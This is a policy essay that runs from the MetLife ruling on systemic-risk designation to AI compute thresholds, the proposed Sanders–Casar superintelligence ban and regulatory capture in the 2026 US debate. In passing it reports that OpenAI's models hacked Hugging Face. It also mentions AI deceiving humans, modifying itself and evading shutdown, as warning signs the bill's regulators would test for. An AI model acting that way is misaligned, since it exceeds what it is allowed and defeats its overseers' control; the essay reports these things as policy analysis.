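| What the council failed to do | Main source of the duty | Would another US agency have the same duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess MetLife's vulnerability to distress | The council's 2012 guidance | Only if its statute or its own policy required this |
| Project the losses | The guidance's definition of a threat | Partly, because any agency has to give reasons for its predictions |
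| Consider the cost | The word "appropriate" in the Dodd-Frank Act, read in the light of *Michigan v. EPA* | It depends on the wording of the agency's statute |

Every federal agency has to admit and explain a change of policy. It is less clear whether every agency also has a duty to project losses. Collyer stated in a footnote that her decision on loss projections rested on the council's contradiction of its own guidance. But she also wrote that, even under a deferential standard, she could not uphold a finding of severe harm when the council had refused to do the analysis. That reasoning would apply even to an agency that had never published guidance.

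Whether an agency must consider cost depends on the statute, not on whether the agency is changing its policy. In *American Waterways Operators v. Wheeler* (2020), the same trial court contrasted the statute at issue with the one in MetLife's case. Trial court rulings can persuade other judges but don't bind them.

### Should a regulator assume that the company fails?

The council's supporters thought Collyer had asked for evidence that systemic-risk regulators can't produce. Andrias and colleagues stressed that Congress had asked whether distress "could" pose a threat, while elsewhere in the Act it used "would." To answer even the easier question, officials have to forecast how millions of people would respond to news that a large company may not pay its debts, and then how they would respond to one another. The professors argued that numerical measures of something so complex are often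 too narrow or even misleading. They added that Congress had restricted the emergency lending officials used in 2008, leaving regulators fewer ways to limit the damage after a company failed.

On appeal, FSOC argued in its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) that the statute takes account of "the inherent uncertainty of financial crises". Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said the council had a duty to address very unlikely events, which is how the failures of Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG would have seemed before 2008.

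A simple calculation supports Lew. Suppose one company has a 1% chance of failing each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has about a 61% chance of surviving fifty years (0.99 to the fiftieth power), and the second about 95%. Fifty years without a failure would be unsurprising for either company, even though one is ten times as likely to fail each year, so a regulator who insisted on an exact probability would often be relying on a guess.

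Macey, Jay and Kim (2016) replied in *Brief of Amici Curiae Academic Experts in Financial Regulation*, on behalf of eight professors who supported MetLife. The Judicial Education Project, an outside group, helped fund the brief. The professors argued that a regulator should first ask whether a company is likely to get into serious trouble. Banks are vulnerable to sudden withdrawals because they promise depositors their money at any time but lend it out for years. An insurer's payments are more predictable, and the professors said a run on the insurance industry had never happened. They also thought the council could have measured the harm to MetLife's trading partners with existing tools, such as the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a hypothetical crisis.

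If runs are very rare, their absence in the past is weak evidence that they won't happen. But officials don't need an exact probability to compare banks and insurers. They can judge whether one company is more fragile than another by comparing their debts and how quickly their customers can withdraw money. The council had promised to do roughly this in 2012.

Jonathan Macey, one of the professors, had suggested a useful middle course in testimony to Congress. Macey (2015) acknowledged that the statute doesn't use the word "probable", but he thought it still required the council to examine distress "as it could plausibly occur". The council could, for example, have described a fall in bond prices and withdrawals large enough to make MetLife fail, then calculated who would lose money and how much. MetLife could have disputed each number. Such a scenario assumes that the company fails but not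 that its creditors lose everything, and nobody has to estimate how likely it is.

### How the appeal ended

The government appealed, calling the ruling "profoundly mistaken", according to American Banker's *FSOC appeals profoundly mistaken MetLife ruling*. After Donald Trump replaced Barack Obama as president, the government and MetLife jointly asked the appeal court to dismiss the case, and it did so on 23 January 2018. Collyer's ruling therefore stood as the opinion of one trial judge, and no higher court decided whether it was correct.

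### How the guidance changed with the government

In 2019, during Trump's first term, the council rewrote its guidance, citing Collyer's ruling. It committed to look first at risky activities across the financial system and to single out a company only if that approach failed. It would assess how likely the company was to fall into financial distress and would designate it only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. In 2023, under President Biden, the council dropped these commitments.

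In March 2026 the council proposed to "walk back recent changes", in the words of ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026). The proposal would restore the priority for activities, the cost-benefit test and the assessment of likelihood, according to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. Under a new "off-ramp", the council would identify steps that a company or its regulators could take to address the threat, and give them time to act, before designating the company.

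The proposed guidance was not final by early October 2026. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) reported that in July the council was still working towards a final version after reviewing public comments. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that the council approved a budget and some minutes in September, but mentions no vote on the guidance.

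A sceptic could argue from these reversals that "systemic risk" means whatever the current government wants. An insurer with the same balance sheet would have faced different tests in 2019 and 2023, though nothing new had been discovered about insurers. The numerical thresholds for mergers, by contrast, stayed in place after the change of government in 2025.

However, the reversals mostly concern how much proof officials need and whether they should focus on companies or activities. The 2026 proposal would still let the council designate a company whose distress could threaten the financial system. Governments also change tax rates and pollution limits after elections, and the reversals look more like this kind of ordinary political disagreement about when to intervene than evidence that systemic risk is an undefined concept.

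A more revealing test is whether evidence could have changed a particular decision. In 2014 MetLife could not have escaped designation by proving that it was very unlikely to fail, because the council assumed that it was already in distress. The council's method therefore made the decision partly arbitrary. Such proof would have counted under the 2019 guidance. Under the 2023 guidance, a company can't rely on it but can still contest the council's account of the damage its distress would do.

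The 2026 proposal would introduce some vagueness of its own by having the council consider "impediments to economic growth and economic security" when identifying risks to financial stability. Officials could use such broad terms to justify leaving almost any company alone, so poorly defined criteria can lead to arbitrary inaction as well as arbitrary rules.

### What an AI regulator would have to show

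An AI regulator would usually start with much less evidence than the council had. MetLife's balance sheet and contracts helped identify who would lose money if it failed, and the 2008 crisis had shown how one company's failure could spread. The council still lost, largely because it didn't turn this information into projections and didn't follow its own published method. No comparable accounts list who would lose influence over government if ministries adopted a particular AI model, and no society has yet gone through gradual disempowerment.

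For some narrower risks, a regulator could meet Collyer's demands. Suppose 800 of a country's 1,000 hospitals order medicines through the same AI model, and an agency wants to impose stricter duties on the model's supplier. The 800 measures exposure, as the council's billions of dollars did. To project the harm from an outage, the agency could have the hospitals practise working without the model for a day. If 700 switched to manual ordering in time and 100 ran short of medicines, the agency would have a specific prediction, which the supplier could challenge by asking for another drill.

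Such a drill would be much harder to design for the loss of political influence, which has no agreed measure. If the agency designated a company anyway, it would risk repeating the council's mistake of listing connections and assuming they lead to disaster. The agency also couldn't count on judges to accept a broad reading of an unclear statute, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

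The arbitrary-and-capricious test that Collyer applied to the council covers agency decisions, not laws passed by Congress. Courts uphold ordinary economic legislation if lawmakers could have had a rational reason for it, although they are stricter when a law restricts speech or other fundamental rights. Congress could therefore limit the size of AI developers without projecting losses as the council had to. A court's approval would not mean that such a law was wise.

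Congress could also word a law so that an agency has less to prove, as it did when it let the council act on a company's size or interconnectedness alone. An AI law might impose extra duties on any company that owns more than 30% of a country's advanced computing capacity. Officials would then have to prove the company's share, but not how its ownership would lead to harm.

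## Compute thresholds and the proposed ban on superintelligence

Legislators have already passed AI laws that require officials to prove very little. These laws usually apply once a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a threshold. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for danger because developers can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

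### How to estimate training compute

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, then about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these "active" ones.

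Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 1.0 × 10²⁶. An inspector could check a developer's reported compute against its hardware. With 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take about 145 days. A tenth of that compute would take only about 15 days, so a developer who reported that amount would have to account for the chips' use during the other 130 days.

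The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Producing every answer uses compute, but answers the developer discards may not be included in the count of training tokens. Two honest engineers could therefore report different totals for the same model. The difference matters only near a threshold, where it could change whether the law applies.

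### Thresholds and caps

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that can make it a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception, so the presumption is rebuttable, like the one in merger law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

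California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year have the full set of duties. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens used about ten times as much compute as the EU threshold and 2% more than California's. If its developer stopped training at 16.6 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.96 × 10²⁵ operations and SB 53 would not apply, although the model would be almost the same.

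Both laws use the number as a threshold that triggers duties such as assessing risks or publishing a safety plan, whereas a cap forbids anyone to exceed it. The distinction matters because any proxy will misclassify some models. A harmless model above a threshold creates unnecessary paperwork for its developer, while a cap prevents anyone from using the model at all.

Two bills in the US Congress go further than the laws in force. Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938 defines an advanced AI system as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a summary by Congress Docket. The bill's text on congress.wiki would prohibit deploying such a system unless its developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026,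 would pause work on advanced AI. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

| Measure | Operations | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ | The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ | The developer must disclose safety information, with more duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
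| S. 2938 (proposed) | 10²⁶ | The developer may not deploy the model without complying with federal evaluation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | 10²⁵ | Work stops until a new federal department has set rules |

The two bills use nearly the same term, "advanced" AI, for thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and the stricter bill has the lower threshold. No published measurement shows that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Legislators arbitrarily picked round numbers near the compute used for the largest models of the time. However, once the number is law, officials have to treat two developers that use the same amount of compute alike. The sceptics' complaint about arbitrary officials therefore applies more to the choice of the number than to its enforcement.

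### Better models from less compute

In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism of these rules, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and training methods had produced small models that outperformed much larger ones, and developers could improve a trained model's results by using more computation for each answer. She expected fixed thresholds to fail and suggested, among other things, adjusting them as the field changes.

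Her point about computation at the time of answering looked prescient within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and other developers soon released similar models.

In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. If that is right, a threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. OpenAI seems to have spent more of its effort on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. Epoch had to infer the comparison because OpenAI had not published either total, and it expected the next generation to use more compute again. Compute still matters, since the most capable models still come from developers with enormous amounts of it.

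Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model may learn much of what the large one can do. If the large model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one took 10²⁴, a rule that counts only the small model's own training would treat it as far less dangerous, because it used 1/200 of the compute. Counting the large model's compute as well would fix this, but the rule could then cover thousands of harmless models that have learned from the output of larger ones.

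### How progress wears a threshold down

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If the factor is six, it will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
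|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |

These rates are very uncertain. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is a reduction by a factor of a little under three each year. Their range was five to fourteen months, or a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8, so a factor of six would be slightly faster than their fastest estimate. They measured how well models predict text, and progress on skills such as hacking or planning could be faster or slower. Some improvements may also help large models more than small ones. Nobody knows whether a threshold will become obsolete in one year or four, which is a good reason to allow revisions.

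A compute threshold is hard to revise because models below it become more capable as the compute needed for a given ability falls, while more models exceed it as developers buy more chips. GPT-4 was one of very few models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations when it came out in March 2023. By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30.

Legislators have to decide which danger a compute threshold addresses before they can know whether to raise or lower it. If the danger comes from the most advanced models, whatever those models can do, they should raise the threshold every year so that it doesn't cover models that have become ordinary. They should lower it if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, because models need less and less compute to gain that ability. S. 2938 would give the Secretary of Energy a role in this decision by allowing the Secretary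 to propose another definition of advanced AI, subject to Congress's approval.

### Does compute measure influence?

A more basic problem is that structural risks such as gradual disempowerment and power concentration depend on what people do with a model after it is trained, while training compute reflects only how the developer made the model.

Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and 300 physicists use it for research. Another trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and it drafts decisions for half of a country's ministries. The second company has much more influence over how people live, but only the first company's model exceeds either threshold.

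Even the total amount of computing can be misleading if it leaves out inference, the computation a model does when people use it. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If customers put 1 trillion tokens a day through the model with 1 trillion active parameters, it will use 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day, and about every seven weeks it will use as much compute as its training run did. A company's inference compute is therefore a better measure of how much work its models are doing than its training compute. But it doesn't show whether a million users are students practising French or officials who no longer read the files themselves.

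SB 53's revenue test tracks influence a little more closely because a company with large sales probably has many customers, but it can miss a laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sells nothing. The EU AI Act uses a more direct proxy. The Commission considers a model's reach, among other factors, when deciding whether to designate it, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This number is crude because it counts a bakery and a defence ministry equally, but it rises as more of society relies on the model.

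Training compute is a more plausible measure of one structural risk, the concentration of control over compute, because only an organisation with many chips can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a reasonable time. But a regulator would learn more about this risk from how many chips each company controls than from the size of its largest model.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating the companies that develop frontier models instead of each model that crosses a threshold. The rules could apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development reached a set amount, such as $1 billion.

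They argue that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves. It may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or combine several models that are each below the threshold. A rule about the company can cover its security, its internal use of AI and its treatment of employees who report problems. Such a rule also doesn't depend on a particular training method, so the shift from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would not have affected whether OpenAI was covered.

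This approach fits structural risks better because companies, not models, accumulate customers and political influence. It resembles the Financial Stability Oversight Council's designations of whole companies, except that it uses a numerical threshold where the council had to use judgement.

But lawmakers would then have to define what counts as a company and as its research spending. A carmaker might spend $2 billion on self-driving software without building a general-purpose model. A developer could split its research among three affiliates that spend $400 million each, unless the law adds their spending together. A joint venture between a cloud provider and a university could belong to either or both. Accountants also have some freedom in deciding what counts as research. Salaries are fairly easy to classify, but the costs of a data centre that trains models at night and serves customers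 during the day are harder.

A spending test would also miss a small group that distils a dangerous model for little money. Legislators can combine the two approaches, as California did. A discussion draft of the federal Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defines both a "frontier model" and a "large frontier developer", according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A rule that requires both conditions will catch fewer harmless companies than a rule that requires either one, but it will also miss more harmful ones.

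### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, propose the strictest rule of this kind. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a temporary pause above 10²⁵ operations.

The proposed ban has two definitions of superintelligence, and its sponsors have described the first differently in two documents. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes in that definition AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Stan's account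 of the bill text agrees with the press release on this point.

The difference could decide whether the ban applies to products already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the legislation. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. Brockman has an interest in praising his own product. But if he is right, Astra matches humans across a broad range of tasks, which makes it superintelligent under the one-page summary. The narrower wording would require it to surpass humans in most tasks.

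The other definition covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. This definition would not cover gradual disempowerment, since no system has to plan it.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, according to Stan, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies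 would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

It is less clear how the bill treats "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. Roll Call reported that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan described self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. If the bill does ban them, the wording matters a great deal, because a ban on deceiving humans could cover a poker program that bluffs. Casar seems to mean something narrower, at least for self-modification. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more advanced versions of itself without human input.

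The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026, and it had not become law by early October. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the unveiling, President Trump had told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence". He had also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, praised them for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Sanders and Casar want Democrats to make the bill a priority if they win both houses in November.

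### Applying the four questions to the bill

**Is the harm defined?** The permanent ban lacks the definite trigger that the pause has. Neither of the sponsors' descriptions specifies whose performance counts as human. Suppose the department lists 100 fields, and a model outperforms the typical worker in 60 of them and the best specialist in 10. The model exceeds human performance in most fields only if the standard is the typical worker. A prison sentence could depend on which standard officials chose. US courts could also strike down the ban as too vague, because a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids.

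Training compute can be measured, within limits. Officials could also measure performance in each of the 100 fields once they had chosen the fields and the standard. The ability to disempower humanity is much harder to measure because nobody can run a full test. The department would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether a model can evade shutdown or break into computers.

**Is the causal path specified?** The sponsors outline a path in which AI improves itself until people can't control it, and then it, or someone using it, causes a catastrophe. This describes accident and misuse more than structural harm. But Sanders also says that companies are "racing towards a cliff", which is a structural explanation. If each company neglects safety because it fears losing to the others, a pause that binds all of them removes that pressure, while voluntary restraint by one of them doesn't.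 The argument is weakest on foreign competition. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements US policy, but the pause would start at once, whether or not other countries joined.

The permanent ban would fit the risk if officials could identify the right systems. The pause fits less well. It would stop work on a general model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations and helps doctors read scans, but not on one that took 9 × 10²⁴ and is better at hacking, unless the provisions on precursors covered it. Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but no one can tell from the compute threshold whether those breakthroughs need models above it.

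The pause has a clear trigger, a compute threshold that determines who has to stop, but its length depends on politics. A president who dislikes the pause could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules, while one who favours it could keep a few posts vacant and prolong it for years.

### The case for crude numbers

Compute thresholds are imprecise, but an imprecise number can be less arbitrary than a better concept that nobody can measure. Speed limits are defensible for the same reason. A sober, skilled driver at 35 miles per hour may be safer than a drunk one at 25, but police enforce a limit of 30 without assessing each driver's skill. Drivers know what the law requires, and an officer who dislikes someone's politics can't change the reading on a speed camera. A duty not to drive "dangerously fast" would match the harm better on paper, but it would give the officer far more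 power.

Speed limits work partly because speed causes harm. A car at 40 mph has 78% more kinetic energy than the same car at 30 mph, and engineers are unlikely to find a way around that soon. Compute is less closely tied to what a model can do, and the relationship changes. A badly set speed limit also does little harm, since a careful driver loses only a few minutes and separate laws cover drunk drivers who stay under the limit.

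On this reasoning, the EU's threshold is fairly easy to defend as a way of choosing which models to examine, because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. California's threshold is similarly defensible because crossing it mainly leads to disclosure. The threshold in the Sanders and Casar pause is much harder to defend, because even a harmless project above it would have to stop, and continuing could mean prison. Supporters could still argue that a mistaken delay is a small harm compared with possible extinction, but that argument depends on how likely extinction is and whether the pause would prevent it, and having a clear threshold is not evidence of either.

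Even a mild compute threshold would regulate something that isn't linked to the loss of human influence in the way that speed is linked to crashes. Yearly tests of whether officials still catch an AI's mistakes would track that harm more closely.

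## Regulatory capture and official discretion in the US debate of 2026

A number written into law limits what officials can decide later, but companies can still influence which number legislators choose. John Cochrane suspects that AI developers ask for regulation to keep newcomers out. Several of the largest developers asked for regulation during 2026, and their proposals are specific enough to show who would pay and who would write the rules.

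### Two routes to capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation and usually get rules that benefit them, because a government can do what no company can do alone, such as forbid competitors to enter a market. One of his examples was that American states in the 1930s tended to allow heavier trucks where trucks competed less with railways.

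A rule can help a company that has to obey it. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $40 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. The larger company may gain more from the smaller one's difficulties than it spends on the tests.

Capture can also occur through information. Regulators often depend on companies for facts that nobody else has, such as what an unreleased model can do. According to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" to describe the advantage that well-resourced participants gain by submitting large amounts of technical material.

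Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argued that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. Airlines and their passengers, for example, both want safe runways. To show the first kind of capture, a critic would need to find a provision that a company sought, that burdens its rivals more than itself, and that does little for safety. To show the second, the critic would need to find a decision that relied on a company's claim when officials had no means of checking it. The case would be stronger if independent evidence later contradicted the claim.

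### What the companies asked for

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a new standards body for the most advanced models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

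AI companies would probably provide most of the new body's funding. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, and any organisation whose model passed certain thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

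Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt, so DeepMind would pay while most of its small rivals would not. But a startup would lose its exemption once its model could compete with DeepMind's. It might then face tests that its competitors had helped design, because Hassabis wants the body to consult frontier companies until it has the expertise to write its own.

Large companies disagreed about the idea. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). Stigler's theory is compatible with both positions, since companies in one industry may gain from different rules, but this means that a company's size alone does not predict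 its position.

OpenAI went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". The rules would cover common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reports. They would apply to the few laboratories with the resources to build frontier models, not to startups or researchers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). OpenAI did not name a bill and left the thresholds to Congress and regulators.

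The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that a well-resourced frontier laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list. If so, the rules would cost OpenAI little, while a less careful rival would have to spend more. A company seeking capture would want this, but safety rules are also meant to make careless companies spend more. OpenAI had another reason to change its position. Its models had hacked Hugging Face in July, and it said a recent jump in capabilities had led it to reconsider some state bills, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

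Two of those bills became law in California on the same day. SB 813 directs a state agency to write criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but doesn't itself require developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI announced its support when both bills were already awaiting the governor's signature, so its endorsement can't have shaped their text. The company may have lobbied privately before then, but the announcement isn't evidence that it did.

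The companies had most control over the White House accord of 29 September, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as unintended hacking, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. According to the text quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, it may make sense to turn these steps into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update the standards. If Congress copied those standards, they would bind companies that had no part in writing them.

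| Measure | Who would bear the direct cost | Who would set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body (proposed) | Mostly frontier companies | The body, at first in consultation with those companies |
| OpenAI's national rules (proposed) | The few companies able to build frontier models | Congress and regulators |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (law) | Auditors, and developers that hire them | California |
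| Joint Commitment (voluntary) | The companies that signed | Those companies, with auditors they choose |

None of these measures puts its direct cost mainly on small developers. A measure that did would most clearly support Cochrane's suspicion. The companies' influence over the standard is more worrying, and it is greatest in the FINRA-style body and the Joint Commitment, where they also have most of the relevant knowledge.

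### What public comments reveal about control of information

US agencies usually invite public comments before they issue a rule, which leaves a written record of who gave officials what evidence. Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington studied 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those shorter than two pages, near-identical copies from mass campaigns, and files without readable text.

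A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. The researchers checked its work against more than 100 documents they had labelled by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1, depending on the form of citation, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented citations.

Business comments contained less research than university comments, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with research. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and about eight times as many research articles. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited over three times as many legal sources as the businesses themselves.

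Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, including 10 businesses and 13 civil society organisations, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. However, 64% of the research papers in businesses' self-citations had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

The study finds little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture. That seems right, but "alone" is an important qualification. Wagner's concern is partly about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes some of volume's effect. Businesses sent more comments than any other group. The researchers also excluded supplementary reports attached to comments and could not measure whether any citation changed an official's mind.

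Counting citations also misses what companies choose to withhold. Suppose a developer writes, without citing anything, that its unreleased model cannot help anyone attack a power station, and a university replies with 30 published papers about older models. The university has supplied more evidence, but the official may still have to rely on the developer because no one else has tested the new model. Companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, which the study doesn't cover.

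### Baker, Amodei and the fear of concentrated power

In August, people argued on X about whether regulation concentrates power or limits it. Gavin Baker, an investor, had claimed on the All-In podcast that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, say that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Anthropic denied this. Baker thanked an Anthropic employee for correcting the record but stood by his wider criticism.

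According to a summary on TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Baker saw only two ways to handle dangerous AI: entrust it to a few companies and politicians, or spread it as widely as possible. He preferred the second because he thought that relying on the goodwill of people with absolute power has rarely turned out well. Zuckerberg had taken a similar position in a manifesto days earlier. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that he considered excessive control by one government or company to be AI's biggest risk.

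Amodei called this "a false choice". He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power but blamed its economics. Models improve as developers use more computing power, and few organisations can afford enough of it. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone download it, but running it still takes chips, so he thought publication would mostly shift power towards whoever owns the most chips. He compared good regulation to the courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does.

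He added that rules can spare small companies, and said that SB 53 completely exempts those with less than $500 million in revenue. That overstates the exemption, which covers only some of the law's duties, but his general point is sound. If the hypothetical $20 million testing duty started at $500 million in revenue, the developer with $100 million in sales would pay nothing. Once its revenue reached $501 million, it would owe about 4% of that revenue, though legislators could avoid such a sudden jump by phasing the duty in.

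David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. He also warned that an AI agency would force companies to wait for approval of their models. If a model earns money for only six months, as Cochrane supposes, a 30-day delay would use up a sixth of that time. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about AI, because opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars' worth of computer chips.

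Both sides fear concentrated power, yet Baker and Sacks conclude that governments should regulate less and Amodei concludes that they should regulate frontier companies more. Better data could settle part of the disagreement:

- **The cost of entry.** If a newcomer needs $2 billion for computing power and $20 million for tests, the tests add 1% to its costs and Amodei's explanation looks better. If approval takes a year, Baker's does.
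- **The number of competitors.** Economists could compare how many companies come close to the best models before and after a rule takes effect, ideally with a similar market that has no such rule.
- **Who runs open models.** If five cloud companies handle 90% of the work that open models do, publishing weights has not spread control very far. If thousands of organisations run them on their own machines, it has.
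- **Behaviour near thresholds.** A cluster of companies with revenue just below $500 million would suggest that the threshold discourages growth.

Neither Amodei's post nor Baker's argument from history includes these figures. The figures also could not resolve Baker's worry about politicians, which depends on how much freedom the law gives them.

### The June export controls

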